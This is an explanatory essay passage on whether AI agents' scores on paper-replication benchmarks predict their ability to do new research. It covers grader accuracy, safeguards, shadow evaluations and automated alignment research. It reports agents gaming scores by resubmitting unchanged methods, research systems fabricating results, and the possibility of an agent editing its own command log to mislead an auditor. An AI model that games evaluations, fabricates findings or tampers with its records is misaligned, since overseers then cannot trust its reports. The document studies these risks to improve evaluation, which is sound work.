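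The audit makes mistakes too. Three people divided up the 396 attempts that started, with one person grading each attempt without seeing the auditor's scores. The auditor's successes matched theirs with an F1 of 0.82. Salunkhe and colleagues don't report precision and recall separately. If the graders found 73 successes, as many as the auditor did, the two would agree on about 60, and each would have 13 that the other lacked. Because each attempt had only one grader, it is unclear how often the auditor was wrong and how often the grader was.

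RECLAIM's 0.82 is for verdicts on whole attempts, while PaperBench's 0.83 is for single rubric items, so the two figures measure different things. A high F1 is also harder to get when successes are rare. If 18% of attempts succeed, as in RECLAIM, a grader who tossed a coin would get an F1 of about 0.27.

The auditor also relies on records that the agent could have changed. The agent can edit the folder that holds its own command log, and Salunkhe and colleagues have no check that would detect an edit. They report no case of an agent changing the log, but keeping it somewhere the agent can't write to would be safer.

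### The right number from the wrong extension

An extension gives an agent less to copy. Edwards and colleagues describe RExBench as robust to contamination because its extensions are new. As the tasks based on published follow-up papers showed, this protection depends on how new the idea is. It also weakens if someone puts the solutions online.

A check of the final number, like the one in RExBench, can pass a program with a bug that hardly changes the result, and it can fail a valid program that uses a slightly different method. Suppose the expert's program scores 80% on average with a standard deviation of one point, and the grader accepts anything from 78% to 82%. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a correct program will fail about 5% of the time. A program with a bug that costs one point will pass about 84% of the time, and one with a bug that costs three points will pass about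 16% of the time. A wider range would reject correct programs less often, but it would also accept more programs with bugs.

Edwards and colleagues found neither kind in RExBench, where the detailed instructions leave the agent few legitimate ways to get a different number from the expert's. If an agent could choose its own dataset or measure, a valid answer might differ greatly.

Extensions that make no difference to the result are a particular risk. If training a model for longer leaves its accuracy unchanged, an agent that submits the original program will get the expected result. Examiners can test for this by grading the unmodified code before any agent attempts the task. If the code passes, the task needs a different target. Examiners can also plant a few realistic bugs in the expert's solution and see how many the grader catches.

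When an extension has no fixed answer, examiners often have to rely on someone's opinion of the finished work. Salunkhe and colleagues give two reasons for caution about using language models for this. In Schmidgall and colleagues' *Agent Laboratory* (2025), language models gave the system's papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while human reviewers gave the same papers 3.8. In Tang and colleagues' *AI-Researcher* (2025), language models compared the system's papers with human originals. The share judged comparable ranged from 13.64% to 81.82%, depending on the judging model.

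### Which safeguards suit which task

| Task | Easiest way round the skill | Useful safeguards | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Find the result in the files or online | Delete stored results, block web searches, read the logs | A short script that computes only the answer |
| Replication | Copy or remember the authors' code | Use new papers, ban the repositories, trace each number to a run | Remembered code and misjudged programs |
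| Extension | Match the hidden result with a wrong or unchanged program | Keep the results private, grade the original code and planted bugs first | Bugs too small to move the result outside the tolerance |

A safeguard that works for one task can spoil another. Hiding the published result is sensible in a reproduction, where the agent only has to run the code and report the output. In a replication, it would also remove figures a careful agent uses to check its work, such as a baseline's accuracy. Tracing where the agent's numbers came from works better there because the agent can still compare them with the published ones. Banning the authors' code would make no sense in an extension like those in RExBench, where the agent has to build on that code.

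Reading the logs helps with all three tasks, but it is expensive. Starace and colleagues estimate that an expert would need about 12 hours to grade one PaperBench submission, which would cost $1,200 at $100 an hour, compared with $66 for their LLM judge. A cheaper option is for a language model to grade everything and for people to check a selection. If few attempts succeed, people can check every pass, which in RECLAIM would mean 73 attempts instead of 400. They should also check a random sample of the failures to find out whether the grader rejects good work.

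## Do these scores predict the ability to do new research?

A company that wants to know whether its model could do AI research on its own needs a test to run before release. Starace and colleagues suggest PaperBench, which they write could measure model autonomy for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, autonomous capabilities for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and machine learning research and development for Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These policies set out which dangerous capabilities the companies test for and what precautions they take if a model has them. The suggestion assumes that an agent's score at rebuilding old research is informative about its ability to do new research.

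The suggestion dates from 2025 and refers to the 2023 and 2024 versions of the policies, so it isn't evidence that any of the three companies now bases a decision on paper replication. OpenAI still assesses the risk that PaperBench was meant to help measure. In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI treats AI self-improvement as a separate category and judges all three models to be below the "High" threshold. It has also cited an internal benchmark of recursive self-improvement, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Neither result is necessarily based on replication scores.

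### What a replication score can rule out

Much of the work in original research is the same as in replication. A researcher with a new idea has to install software, implement the method, run baselines and find bugs. An agent that can't do these things can't test its own ideas, so failure at replication is evidence against its ability to do new research. Salunkhe and colleagues note that people discuss reproduction as a prerequisite for the research a self-improving system would do.

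Success on these tests is less informative than failure, because a skill can be necessary for research without being sufficient. Suppose a research project succeeds only if the agent does the engineering correctly, with probability *e*, and chooses its questions and judges its evidence well, with probability *j*. If the two are independent, the chance of success is *e* × *j*. For an agent with *j* = 0.05, raising *e* from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the chance of success from 2.5% to 4.5%, and perfect engineering would raise it only to 5%. An agent with *e* = 0.5 and *j* = 0.6 would succeed 30% of the time, despite being a worse engineer than the first agent at *e* = 0.9.

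An agent may be able to do new research even if it scores low on replication. A poor scaffold or a short time limit can lower its score. Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, for example, nearly doubled in a different scaffold. A low score should reassure a company only if its examiners tried hard to raise it. Replication also requires reconstructing someone else's methods from an incomplete description, which researchers don't have to do when they choose their own. An agent that is bad at guessing a missing batch size might still run its own experiments well.

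How much the missing judgement matters depends on the risk being assessed. Salunkhe and colleagues point out that, according to Anthropic and OpenAI, researchers at both companies increasingly have agents run experiments but decide for themselves which results to trust. If engineering takes 60% of a researcher's time and agents reduce that to nothing, the research goes 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times as fast, even though the agents contribute no judgement. A replication score could be quite relevant to a speed-up like that, but it is much weaker evidence that an agent could run a project alone.

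### Two questions without a published answer

Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues tested whether agents can run a project alone in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* In their method, which they call a *shadow evaluation*, an agent works on the central question of a paper that is not yet public, without seeing the paper. The paper's authors then review the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up or remember the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

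The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. One is about whether researchers can separate, measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other is about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when TabPFN becomes less accurate on new data, without knowing the correct answers. The alarm should also ignore harmless changes in the data. Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPUs and access to the web.

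The agents read the literature, debugged GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But they rejected both papers, giving the one on personality traits 2 out of 6 and the one on TabPFN 1 out of 6.

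David Africa, who reviewed the first paper, objected that the agent had no principled reason for choosing traits such as "formal" and "cheerful". The agent had also trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words, so a model could score well just by learning those words.

The other agent tried several signals from inside TabPFN, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this a kind of "'proof by example' fallacy". The agent instead proposed an alarm that was very close to existing methods. The alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data and 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

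A replication would hardly have tested for these mistakes, because the original authors would already have chosen the measures, the data and the claim.

According to the logs, both agents narrowed their search early. The first planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The second tried six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended accepting a draft, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, and neither started again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They were honest about their results, though, and gave up attractive claims that their experiments didn't support.

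Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check whether the scaffold had caused the earlier failure. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days. It found a real dataset to test on, but its experiments were again too small and it made no new contribution. The same model scored 31.8% on PaperBench in *AgentTime*, so a model can do a fair amount of a replication and still fail at a project like this.

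Two papers are a very small sample. If agents could answer half of all such questions well enough to be accepted, two out of two papers would still be rejected a quarter of the time. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had a preferred approach of their own. The agents also had to produce a paper even if they had nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards its sweeping negative claim.

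No human researcher attempted the questions under a six-day limit, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall came from lack of time. Kirgis and colleagues think more time would have made little difference, because the agents left much of their budget unused. They also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they published the reviews so that others can check their interpretation.

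### The same model with a score to improve

Claude Opus 4.8 did much better when it could measure its own progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and UC Berkeley, agents looked for training methods that reduce ten known faults in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and complying with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and got a score, and it could see what the others had found.

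The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closes:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Each fault has three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues take the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap that a method closes on them. With two benchmarks, a method that closes half of the gap on each scores √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. A method that closes 0.9 of one gap and 0.1 of the other has the same ordinary average but scores √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. An agent therefore gains little by fixing one benchmark and neglecting the rest. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

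For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In an early trial on a production model, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 and brought it to 65% on an automated safety audit. The released version, which had Anthropic's full safety training, reached 72%.

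Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The researchers covered seven of the faults, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. Starting the agents from a human idea made no visible difference.

These agents chose their own methods, and the methods worked outside the tests they were optimising for, which is more than a replication requires. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with people is unequal. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods were scored with a random error whose standard deviation was two points, the highest score would be about five points too high. The human baseline was also low for three of the seven faults, where no human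 idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities.

The agents also stayed close to the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic technique. Of their 1,601 methods, 39 (2.4%) involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of these became a reported result.

Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. People had already picked the faults and chosen and validated the benchmarks, so the agents never had to decide what would count as evidence, which is where the agents in the shadow evaluations failed. Both studies used the same model, so the quality of the feedback probably explains much of the difference in results, although the scaffolds and tasks also differed.

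How worrying or reassuring the two rejections are therefore depends on how much of AI research consists of improving a known score. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know the proportion. Replication scores are probably a better guide to this kind of research than to open-ended research, because a replicating agent also has a known number to match.

### Why open-ended work is hard to score

If agents do well when they have a score to improve, a language model's reviews of their papers could serve as that score. In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) tested how far such reviews can be trusted. They summarised eight outstanding papers from ICML 2025 and had six autonomous research systems write a manuscript on each topic. Three of the 48 attempts produced nothing, and eight of the 45 manuscripts were too short to review. The automated reviewers of a conference for AI-written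 research accepted 10 of the other 37.

Each of those 10 then got three human reviews. The reviewers mostly leaned towards rejection, and noted fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews. That is a share of reviews, so it doesn't give the number of papers with such claims.

Human reviewers may have missed some fabrications too. One of the systems, CycleResearcher, runs no experiments, so any new experimental result in its papers must be made up. Some of its manuscripts still passed the automated review, and human reviewers noted fabrication in only 33% of their reviews of its manuscripts, the lowest rate for any system. The low rate may not mean that reviewers missed fabrications, because two of the eight original papers argue for a position, and a manuscript on such a topic may need no experiments. Gaddipati and colleagues did not check the experiments behind any of the manuscripts.

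The automated and human overall ratings correlated at only 0.29. With ten papers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.8, so the true agreement could be good or non-existent. All ten papers had already passed the automated review, which removes much of the variation in the automated ratings and tends to lower a correlation. No human reviewers read the 27 rejected papers, so it is unknown whether the automated reviewers turned down good work. The systems mostly ran on older models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, and newer ones may invent less.

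Automated reviewers can be too generous or too harsh. Agent Laboratory's papers got much higher ratings from automated reviewers than from people. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' own reviewer rejected every draft, but one of the outside reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its review in their final reports. The agents' own reviewer looks better in hindsight, but as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

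Acceptance by human reviewers is better evidence, and a few systems have achieved it. One of three manuscripts by AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. That year, a system called Zochi also had a paper accepted at ACL, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

Peer review is noisy, however. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them, and each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A developer can exploit this noise by submitting many papers. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of 20 gets in is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. An acceptance is hard to interpret unless the developer also reports how many papers the reviewers turned down.

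The worst case is a mistake that nobody notices. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could look convincing and still contain critical errors that both people and agents miss, even if no agent tries to sabotage it. Unlike a replication, new research has no published number to compare against, which might reveal the error.

### A study that could settle it

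The studies above used different agents on different tasks, so they can't show how well replication scores predict research ability. The link could be weak, since even o1's scores on PaperBench and PaperBench Code-Dev, a version of the same benchmark, were only loosely related.

To measure how well these scores predict the ability to do new research, researchers would have to have the same agents reproduce a study, replicate one, extend one and answer an unpublished research question. The tasks should come from the same fields and be newer than the models' training data. People should attempt some of the research questions with the same time and computing budget. Experts would then review all the papers without knowing which ones came from agents.

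A high correlation between replication and research scores would not be enough, because newer models tend to be better at everything. The researchers would also need to know whether replication scores predict research quality among agents of similar general ability. A *partial correlation* estimates this. If *a* is the correlation between replication and research, *b* between replication and general ability, and *c* between research and general ability, it is

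(*a* − *bc*) / √[(1 − *b*²)(1 − *c*²)]

Suppose that the correlation between replication scores and research quality (*a*) is 0.8, and that their correlations with general ability (*b* and *c*) are both 0.9. The partial correlation between replication scores and research quality, controlling for general ability, is then (0.80 − 0.81) / 0.19, or about −0.05. Replication scores would predict research quality only because both rise with general ability. A company could still use the scores for screening, but they would stop predicting research quality if developers began to train models specifically on replication.

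Such a study would be expensive. With 12 agents, an observed correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04 to 0.87, so a dozen is barely enough to distinguish it from zero. If each agent attempted 20 research questions at $3,000 per attempt, model use alone would cost $720,000, and experts would have 240 papers to review.

A cheaper experiment could test whether the agents' weakness is judgement. Researchers could repeat the shadow evaluations and, in half of the runs, have an expert choose the datasets and measures and tell the agent when to abandon an approach. The agent would do everything else. If reviewers rated those papers much higher, poor judgement was holding the agents back. If the papers were still bad, the agents would have other weaknesses that the shadow evaluations had not revealed.
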